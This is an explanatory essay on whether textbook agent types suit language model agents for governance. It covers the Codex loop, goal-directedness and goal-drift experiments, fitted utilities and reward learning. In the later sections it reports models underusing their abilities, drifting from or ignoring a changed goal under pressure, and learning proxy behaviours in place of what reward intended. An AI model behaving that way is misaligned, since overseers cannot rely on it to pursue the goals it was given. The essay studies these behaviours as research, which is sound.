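# Do textbook agent types fit language model agents well enough to govern them?

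## What are the textbook agent types, and what is a language model agent made of?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Textbooks sort agents into a few types by how they choose their actions, from following fixed rules to calculating expected benefit. Many of the agents that organisations now deploy are a newer kind built around a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model runs inside software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it.

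Governments, standards bodies and companies are working out how much oversight language model agents need. Many of their schemes assign each system to a tier, a class with a fixed set of duties or controls, based on its design, the permissions its operator gives it, or its behaviour in tests and in use. The textbook types seem to offer a ready-made vocabulary for describing the design, because they are widely known and exactly defined, but they are older than language model agents.

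### Agent function and agent program

The usual definitions come from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. University courses such as *CS143* at Drake University still teach them. The book's second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one instant, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far.

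The chapter then distinguishes the agent function from the agent program. The agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action. The lecture slides for *Intelligent Agents* write it as f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all percept sequences and A is the set of actions. The agent program is the procedure that runs on a machine and carries out that function. In principle, one could write down the function without looking inside the machine, by feeding in every possible percept sequence and recording the resulting action.

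In practice the table would be far too large to store. A heating controller that takes one of thirty possible temperature readings every half-hour would need about 10^71 rows to cover a single day. Russell and Norvig estimate that chess would need 10^150 or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Designing an agent therefore means finding a small program that produces the right entries without storing them, and the textbook types are families of such programs.

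This definition of an agent excludes very little. Russell and Norvig concede that a pocket calculator would qualify, and they describe the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They also equate an agent with what control engineers call a controller, so a heating controller is a fair example to illustrate each type.

### The types, on one heating controller

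Suppose the controller reads the room temperature and the clock every half-hour and switches a heater on or off.

A **simple reflex agent** matches the current percept against condition-action rules and ignores everything earlier. The heater needs only one rule, which turns it on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The rules don't have to be written statements. Russell and Norvig allow a set of logic gates, and Alex's *The Structure of Agents (Russell Norvig)*, a reader's notes on the fourth edition, adds a neural circuit. This design works only where the current percept contains everything the decision depends on.

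A **model-based reflex agent** keeps an internal state. At each step it updates the state using the previous state, its last action, the new percept and a model of the world, then applies a rule to the result. The fourth edition of *Intelligent Agents* divides the model into a transition model (how the world changes, with and without the agent's actions) and a sensor model (how the state of the world is reflected in percepts). Suppose that in the controller's model, the room loses half a degree per half-hour with the heater off. The last reading was 20.5 and the new one is 18. A closed room does not cool that fast, so the controller records an open window, and a second rule keeps the heater off while a window is open. Given the same reading of 18, the simple reflex controller would turn the heater on despite the open window.

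A **goal-based agent** has a description of desirable situations and uses its model to look for actions that lead to one. Suppose the goal is at least 20 degrees at seven in the morning. At five, the room is at 17.5 degrees, and each half-hour of heating adds one degree. The four half-hours allow sixteen on-off schedules. Heating throughout gives 21.5 degrees, heating for any three half-hours gives at least 20, and anything less falls short, so five schedules reach the goal and the program may pick any of them. If the household moves the deadline to eight, the same program finds new schedules, whereas somebody would have to rewrite a reflex controller's rules.

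Unlike the reflex designs, this design works out the consequences of actions. Storing a destination is not enough. Russell and Norvig describe a taxi whose internal state includes that it is driving home, and which has a rule for refuelling on the way, but they still class it as a model-based reflex agent.

A **utility-based agent** replaces the yes-or-no goal with a number for each outcome, its utility, and weighs the numbers by probability. Fjellheim, in *Making Simple Decisions*, lecture slides on a later chapter of the textbook, sets out the rule. For an action a, the expected utility is

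EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) × U(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, P(s′ | a) is the probability of s′ if the agent takes action a, given its evidence about the world, and U(s′) is the utility of s′. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

In the heater example, each schedule counts as one action. A room that is at least 20 degrees at seven scores 10 points, a colder room scores 0, and each half-hour of heating subtracts 1 point. There is also a 20% chance of wind, which would lower the final temperature by 1.5 degrees. Three half-hours of heating then have an expected score of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5. Four half-hours keep the room warm in either weather and score 10 − 4 = 6, so the controller heats throughout. If the chance of wind drops to 5%, the shorter schedule scores 6.5, so the controller chooses it instead. The goal-based controller cannot weigh the risk of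 a cold room against the extra heating.

The arithmetic is easy here because the example supplies the numbers. Fjellheim warns that getting the probabilities requires a complete causal model, and that working out the utility of a state may itself require search or planning. A utility-based agent does not always need such a complete model. The fourth edition describes model-free agents, which learn which action is best in a situation without learning what the action does to the environment.

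A **learning agent** is any of these four with machinery for improvement attached. Russell and Norvig give it four parts:

- The performance element chooses the actions. It is the whole of what the earlier definitions called the agent.
- The critic compares results with a fixed performance standard.
- The learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element.
- The problem generator proposes actions whose main value is the information they yield.

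In the heating case, the critic might score each morning by the occupants' complaints and the fuel bill. The learning element might raise a simple reflex controller's threshold from 20 degrees to 21, or correct a utility-based controller's estimate of the chance of wind. The problem generator might start the heating late one Sunday to measure how fast the room warms. Any of the four designs can therefore learn, although popular lists often present the learning agent as a fifth type. Russell and Norvig add that the performance standard must be outside the agent, because an agent that could edit the standard could make it fit whatever the agent already does.

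### Types describe programs, and "architecture" has two meanings

Two controllers can behave identically and still belong to different types. If the chance of wind is fixed at 20%, the utility-based controller's choice depends only on the time and the current temperature. With 48 half-hours and thirty possible readings, there are 1,440 combinations. An engineer could compute the choice for each one, store the results in a table and delete the calculation. The new program would be a simple reflex agent, because it only looks up a rule for the current percept, but its agent function would be the same. Someone who logged only temperatures and switch positions would have to read the code to tell which program was running.

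Russell and Norvig also write that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, but that its program need not contain one. Their example of a vacuum cleaner that sucks up dirt when it detects it, and otherwise moves to the next square, is rational under the scoring they set for it, yet has no utility function. The claim that an agent acts like a utility maximiser therefore needs different evidence from the claim that it is a utility-based agent.

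The word "architecture" has two senses in writing about agents. Russell and Norvig use it for the computing device with its sensors and actuators, as in their equation "agent = architecture + program". Most other writers use it for the structure of the program. Wooldridge's lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents*, quote a definition by Pattie Maes on which an architecture specifies an agent's component modules and how they interact. Even the slides for Russell and Norvig's own chapter use the second sense when they list reflex, goal-based and utility-based "agent architectures" at the end. Writers on governance use the second sense too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats agents built on language models as one "agentic AI architecture" among several. In a rule that ties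 oversight to an agent's architecture, the word almost certainly refers to the agent's components and their connections, and "design" is a safer word for that.

### The parts of a language model agent

A language model agent has five main parts. The model weights are the numbers in the neural network that are set by training. They determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any given text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually from the developer or deployer, that comes before the user's request. Tools are operations the model can call, such as running a command or searching the web. Memory is whatever the system carries forward from earlier steps. The loop is the software that sends text to the model, carries out the tool calls in its output and sends back the results.

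For Reid and colleagues, the loop makes the system an agent, and they exclude anything without one. They call the software that runs the loop the harness and reserve "scaffold" for added tools and modules. A looser usage, which is common and more convenient, counts all the software around the model as the scaffold. They describe each pass through the loop as planning, acting and observing. By "plans" they mean that the agent produces outputs that would be associated with planning if they came from a person. The textbook test for a goal-based agent concerns the program's procedure, so a system that plans in their sense may or may not be goal-based.

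OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces one such loop in unusual detail. It follows Codex, a programming agent that runs on the user's own computer, as it handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains the system-level instructions, the list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
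2. The model receives the prompt and produces some reasoning and a tool call, here a command to display the README.
3. Codex runs the command on the computer and appends the reasoning, the call and the file's contents to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt, which begins with an exact copy of the old one, and produces its next output. Further tool calls go through the same steps.
5. When the output is a message to the user with no tool call in it, the loop stops. In the trace the message reports that the diagram is in place.

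The user then objects that the diagram lacks a bike shed. Codex adds the objection to everything before it and starts the loop again.

The Codex prompt specifies which folders the agent may write to and when to ask the user for approval. A sandbox, or restricted environment, also confines the commands that Codex runs through its own command-line tool. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user connects from other servers, which Bolin notes have to enforce their own limits. Two installations with the same model and loop can therefore differ a good deal in what they can damage.

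*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of such systems, expresses the loop in symbols. At step t, the agent receives a partial observation O_t of its environment. It updates its memory M_t using the previous memory, the new observation, its last reasoning and the feedback from its last action. The model then draws reasoning Z_t from the distribution P_θ(Z_t | M_t, O_t) and an action A_t from π_θ(A_t | Z_t, M_t), where θ stands for the weights. In the Codex trace, the README's contents are an observation, the growing prompt is the memory and the display command is an action. The equations have no separate symbol for a goal or a utility function. The user's request enters as text, in the same stream as the file contents.

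Both steps are random draws, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. The agent function therefore has to assign probabilities to actions. Russell and Norvig say in a footnote that one would have to try each percept sequence many times to fill in the table for an agent that randomises.

Each request Codex makes to the model is stateless, meaning the server does not rely on a stored conversation, so Codex sends the whole history every time. That history has to fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the model continues from that list. Other agents keep a database outside the prompt and copy selected passages back in. In all these cases, the software around the model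 determines which parts of the percept sequence reach the weights. The prompt can be read as one very long current percept or as an internal state built up from many earlier ones, and the agent's classification under the reflex definitions depends on which reading is used.

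## Is a language model agent a reflex agent or a goal-based agent?

The same model can be part of a reflex agent or a goal-based agent, depending on the software around it, and in some set-ups both descriptions are correct. Suppose an engineer gives the heating controller's job to a language model, then changes only the surrounding software and leaves the model's weights the same.

### One model in four set-ups

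In the simplest set-up, the software sends the language model a text every half-hour with the instructions, the time and the current temperature, and the model replies "on" or "off". Nothing carries over from one text to the next. This meets the definition of a simple reflex agent, because the action depends only on the current percept. Suppose the instructions also state the goal of 20 degrees at seven and the effect of half an hour's heating, and the model writes out the possible schedules before it answers. The program then also meets the definition of a goal-based agent, because it has a description of a desirable situation and uses a model of the world to find actions that lead to it. The two definitions can both apply because the first concerns which information the program uses and the second concerns how the program uses it.

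If the software instead keeps the conversation and resends it with each new reading, the model receives both the earlier 20.5 degrees and the current 18, and can answer "off" because a window is probably open. The transcript works as an internal state, but the software fits the model-based reflex agent only loosely, because that design uses a model of the world to update its state and this software only appends text. The language model has to infer the open window again at each call, unless the transcript already includes a reply that mentions it. The table-driven agent, which *Intelligent Agents* introduces mainly to explain why it would fail, is a closer match. It adds each percept to a list and looks up the whole list in a table, while the chat software builds a similar list and passes it to a neural network.

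In a loop with tools, the model can read the thermometer, fetch a weather forecast and operate the switch, and the software returns each result. The transcript now records the agent's actions and their effects, so the model-based reflex definition fits better. Whether the agent is also goal-based depends on how it produces its next call. The model may fetch the forecast because it has worked out that wind would change which schedule succeeds, or because similar transcripts in its training data usually continue with a forecast. The user's request for a warm room at seven is not enough to make the agent goal-based, just as a stored destination was not enough to make Russell and Norvig's taxi goal-based.

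The last set-up adds a written plan. The software instructs the model to list several schedules, predict the temperature at seven under each, choose one, and start again if a reading departs from the prediction. The text then includes every step of the goal-based design, but the agent is goal-based only if the plan controls its actions. If the model would operate the switch the same way after someone replaced the written schedule with a different one, the plan does not affect the actions, and the agent's type depends on how the model actually chooses them.

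### Three levels of description

The classification also depends on the level at which one describes the system. At the level of the weights, all four set-ups are identical, and every call starts afresh from the text it receives. The network is a simple reflex agent with a very large percept if one judges it by the information it uses. This label doesn't specify how the network gets from text to token. The network could work out the consequences of several actions internally, and researchers would have to examine it to find out whether it does.

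The second level is the running loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, requires an agent to observe the effects of its actions and adapt to them. By this standard, the single reply is not an agent, because no later step can use the result.

The third level is the goal stated in the text. A description at this level ignores the mechanism and covers what the system is supposed to achieve and what information it has. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Allen Newell called this the knowledge level and contrasted it with the symbol level, which covers the mechanisms. At the knowledge level, the agent's type depends on the wording of the prompt. In any of the four set-ups, "at least 20 degrees at seven" describes a goal, and "on below 20, off otherwise" describes a reflex rule. The table assumes a prompt that names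 the goal.

| Set-up | Weights | Running loop | Goal stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Simple reflex | Simple reflex; also goal-based if the reply works through outcomes | Goal-based |
| Chat with history | Simple reflex | Model-based reflex, loosely; also goal-based if the replies work through outcomes | Goal-based |
| Loop with tools | Simple reflex | Model-based reflex; also goal-based if predicted results determine the calls | Goal-based |
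| Loop with a plan | Simple reflex | Goal-based if the plan controls the actions; otherwise model-based reflex | Goal-based |

Russell and Norvig's types classify programs, so it is natural to apply them to the running loop. The loop is also the hardest level to classify, because an engineer can read its code and the prompt, but the step that matters, from transcript to next action, happens inside the network.

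General accounts of agents seldom separate these levels. *AI Agents* (Krishnan, 2025), a survey that relies heavily on vendors' descriptions, lists the textbook types, puts agents built on language models in a new category, and adds that many practical systems combine elements of several types. The last point agrees with the table. But the survey also gives "rule-based agents" as another name for goal-based agents, whereas in Russell and Norvig's scheme the reflex agents are the ones that run on rules. Readers therefore cannot assume that "goal-based" in a product description has its textbook meaning.

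### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the type

One might hope to fill in the uncertain entries by watching what the agent does. But the heating controller that looked up stored choices behaved exactly like the one that calculated them, and the table-driven agent extends this result to agents that depend on their history. Since it looks up the entire history, it can reproduce whatever another agent does over a limited number of steps, even if the other agent is a planner. Alex gives the size of the table for a set of possible percepts P and a lifetime of T steps:

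|P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T

The table needs one entry for every possible history of every length. With 10 possible percepts and 20 steps, that is about 1.1 × 10^20 entries.

Such tables are far too large to build, so a language model agent that copes with prompts nobody has written before must compute its answers more compactly. This rules out a literal table but not a reflex agent, because the compact program could be a large set of reflex rules that generalise well, a search through possible outcomes, or some mixture.

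Changing an agent's circumstances is more informative than watching it for longer. *Intelligent Agents* describes the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then pulls the caterpillar in. The wasp seems to be following a sensible plan. But if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, even after dozens of repetitions.

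### Goals defined by behaviour

Some researchers avoid the question of mechanism by defining goals through behaviour. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that it is reasonable to treat a system as a rational agent with goals if doing so yields useful predictions. On this account, a table-driven copy of a planner has the same goals as the planner, since the same predictions work for both. The stance is adequate for predicting what the heating agent will do next, but it is less help in working out which part of the system to change to make it behave differently.

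In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a more demanding test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter swaps the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, these figures swap too. A mouse that can discover the change, for instance over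 repeated trials, will start going left. The switch is evidence that the mouse was going right because of the cheese.

Whether a machine counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep switching as before, so they do not count it as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as one. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it is fixed once training ends.

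A language model agent is harder to classify, although its weights are also frozen. If someone adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the switch now cools the room, or if the loop returns readings that fall whenever the heater is on, the agent may reverse its switching. The policy has then adapted if it is defined as a mapping from temperatures to switch positions, but not if it is defined as a mapping from complete prompts to outputs, because the same weights would always have given that response to that prompt. Anyone who applies the test to such an agent has to state which definition they are using.

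Passing the test is still some evidence that the program is goal-based, since a goal-based program can adjust to new circumstances without anyone rewriting its rules. It is not proof, because a large enough table could also contain suitable entries for a switch that cools.

### Looking for goals and plans inside a model

Interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, can address the mechanism directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models selected future outputs before generating the tokens in between. Arghal, Chen and colleagues also looked for both a goal and a plan in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved one square at a time through grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid, including the walls and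 the goal square.

The researchers recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning. They then trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from these activations. The better of two kinds of probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It labelled between 83% and 99% of goal squares as the goal, depending on the size of the grid, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from the model's poor map of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

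Another set of probes was designed to recover the next ten moves at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, the best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to recover. Random guessing is a low standard here, since successive moves towards a distant square often go in the same direction. The probes could therefore have beaten chance partly by detecting a general heading, such as "down and to the right", rather than a worked-out route.

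A probe can also pick up information that plays no part in choosing the action. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result does little to isolate a goal or plan that controls the moves.

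In one of Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests, a locked door blocked the path, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A program that simply searched for the shortest path would not make these detours. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The experiment as a whole is good evidence that the model represents where the goal is and something about its upcoming moves, but it does not establish that the model chooses moves by comparing their outcomes.

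### Effort towards a stated goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models make full use of their abilities in pursuit of a goal in the prompt. They separate this from how well the model performs, because a weak model may be trying as hard as it can. In simplified notation, their score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

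where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_capable is the result the model would get if it fully used the abilities it has. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

The hard part is estimating R_capable, which the researchers did by testing the subtasks separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block's height is noisy, with a typical error of 10%, and the model may measure any number of times. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated which two blocks the model would have chosen with errors of that size. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with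 three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models fell short of a full score. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in much the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model.

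That property differs from having an explicit goal. A low score could come from a competing goal that the prompt does not mention, and Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A perfect score would not show that the program is goal-based either, because the formula contains only results. The score does show that a goal's presence in the prompt is a poor guide to how much of its ability the agent will use to pursue that goal.

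### Whether the stated goal keeps control

If an agent consults its stated goal at every step, the goal should still determine its actions late in a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with four models, each managing a simulated share portfolio. They explicitly adopt Dennett's stance and make no claims about the models' internal states. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while it received emails and news items urging lower emissions. Their main drift score is how far the proportion of the budget invested in line with the goal falls below that in an undisturbed run, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 0.2.

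With a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt nearly eliminated the drift, but drift returned in a harder test, where the prompt told the agents to pursue profit temporarily and then go back to reducing emissions. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in 240 runs.

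Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own past responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. The agents seemed to continue the pattern of their earlier outputs. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

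Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a second simulation, in which the agent set the order of patients in a hospital emergency room, only Qwen3-235B retained notable drift after taking over under the same kind of pressure. Inherited drift therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

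A goal-based agent should change course when someone changes its goal, as the heating controller did when the household moved the deadline. Another experiment by Menon and colleagues comes close to testing this directly. They ran each model for 15 steps with the profit goal, then edited the system prompt to set the emissions goal and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models changed course immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

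These agents all did the same job with the same goals, but the line of text stating the goal controlled the actions of only some of them. Classifying them by their components and prompts would have put them all in the same type. The experiment still does not show which of them are goal-based. The simulation has only two goals, so an agent could switch between them with two reflex rules, one for each wording of the prompt. An agent that failed to switch might be following a habit or pursuing a goal it had inferred from the whole transcript. Menon and colleagues leave open whether those models missed the change or disregarded it.

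### Agents without a task

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. Szeider (2025) did not supply one in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*. He ran each of six models three times in a loop with persistent memory, for ten cycles per run. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The output of each cycle became part of the input to the next.

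In seven runs the agents set themselves a project and carried it out, in four they designed experiments on their own thinking, and in seven they wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature. None stopped or wandered aimlessly. Every run of GPT-5 and o3 produced a project, and every run of Claude Opus 4.1 produced reflections, while Grok 4 did something different each time. In one run, o3 set itself the goal of building a knowledge base, turned to how ants find their way, designed a new search algorithm and wrote a program to test it, although it could not run the code.

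The same system prompt weakens this evidence of built-in goals because it gave the agent a vague goal. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included an instruction to choose proactively what to explore. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training data and to biases in how the models are built. Each model was run only three times, so even the consistent results are tentative.

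Written intentions did not always control behaviour in the runs. In one small example, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. In the o3 run, by contrast, the project continued from cycle to cycle until the end. The loop produced its own goal text, which was not in the operator's prompt, and then acted on it for most of the run.

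## Does a language model agent maximise utility, and does it learn?

Calling a language model agent a utility maximiser can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a utility function fits the agent's choices, which means we can assign each outcome a number so that the agent usually picks the outcome with the higher number. A stronger claim is that the agent represents such numbers internally. The strongest claim is that the agent chooses actions by calculating their expected utility, and only this would make it a utility-based agent in the textbook sense.

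The heating controllers show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. The controller that looks up stored choices fits a utility function, but its program contains no utilities. If an engineer added a display that calculates a comfort score but left the switch following the 20-degree rule, that controller would represent utilities without using them to act.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

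Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for evidence of all three in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

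They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the value is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the formula predicts that the model will choose x 76% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded answers, and the researchers test the result on comparisons they left out of the fit.

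The fitted utilities predicted these comparisons better for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The largest had cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas coin flips would produce them in 25%. These models rank the outcomes in a fairly stable way. But a program that scored each sentence by how pleasant it sounds would also avoid cycles, so the fit doesn't show what the ranking is based on.

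### How far the preferences depend on the question

If small changes to a question reversed the answers, the utilities would reflect the questions more than the model. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long software-engineering logs. In each case the new utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

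Even when the correlation is strong, many pairs of closely ranked outcomes can switch order. Almost any wording will rank a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike, and widely separated pairs like this one raise the correlation most. The software logs were also unrelated to the outcomes in the questions. In the share-trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, by contrast, the surrounding text pushed against the agents' goal, and some agents drifted from it.

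The order of the options sometimes decided the answer. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models express indifference this way because the question offers no other way to do so. They found that treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities much better at predicting other choices. However, the models might instead have a weak preference that is overridden by a habit of choosing one letter. Averaging over both orders would cancel out that habit and improve the fit too. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would help separate the two explanations. The averaged utilities are an imperfect guide to how an agent behaves at work, because it usually meets a choice once, with the options in one order.

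The form of the question matters most for the paper's most striking results. From the forced choices, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked outright. A modest shift in the answers could also change the rate a great deal. The calculation fits the utility of N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b, with a and b estimated separately for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b / a). With a at 0.2, a difference in b of 0.46 gives a rate of about ten to one, and 0.92 gives about a hundred to one. Both differences are small on the fitted utility scale, which runs from about −3 to 3.

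### Signs of utilities inside the model

To look for internal utilities, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's fitted utility. In larger models, the probes' predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The network received each outcome on its own, so the probes can't have been detecting a comparison between two options. The activations therefore contain information about how highly the model will rank an outcome but, as with the grid map that Arghal and colleagues found, this doesn't establish that the information controls the choice.

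### From a ranking to expected utility

A utility-based agent also weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, which requires more than a ranking. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 predict the same choices among three certain outcomes as utilities of 10, 1 and 0. But if the agent can choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with even odds of the best and worst, which has an expected utility of 5, it would take the middle outcome under the first set of utilities and gamble under the second. In the Thurstonian fit, the spacing between utilities depends on how consistently the model answers, so any test of expected utility on this scale assumes that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences.

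Mazeika and colleagues ran such a test by adding lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The same was true when the description gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

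The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but these models still often named another option.

One result in the paper fits poorly with the idea of a consistent maximiser. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a sum t months away is divided by 1 + kt for some constant k. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its choice just because time has passed. If k is 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,150 is worth $479 today and the $1,000 is worth $455, so the agent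 plans to wait for the larger payment, but after the year has passed it takes the $1,000 instead.

All of these tests check how well a model's answers fit a formula. A model that had learned how people write about money, risk and paintings might give similar answers without calculating expected utility. The tests also used separate questions rather than a task to work through with tools, and none of the models was newer than about the start of 2025. There is fairly good evidence that utilities fit the choices of large models and suggestive evidence of an internal ranking, but it remains open whether any of the tested models chooses by computing expected utility.

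### Why reward is not the agent's utility function

In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In textbook terms, the grader is part of the critic, so its score is not the agent's utility function, which would be part of the performance element. The grader is used in training, and the finished agent can run without it.

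An agent may also learn something other than what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. In training, running right led to the coin, so either behaviour earned the reward. *Physics of RL*, an online essay that models such training mathematically, describes an extreme case in which an agent could earn high reward by memorising a table of good actions for every training task, without representing reward at all.

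A realistic agent might rely on a large collection of habits instead. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the model's actions. For example, a pattern could make an agent grab rubbish whenever its rubbish detector is active near the centre of its field of view. Training may strengthen this pattern because it earns reward, but the pattern is a condition-action rule that doesn't include reward.

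Training can even spread traits that earn no reward themselves. Suppose half of an agent's attempts begin by restating the task, and 60% of those attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If training makes the agent copy its successful attempts, restating the task will rise from 50% to 60% of attempts, even if the grader gives no credit for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small simulated policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward function was the same in every setting, but traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

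### When a model does pursue reward

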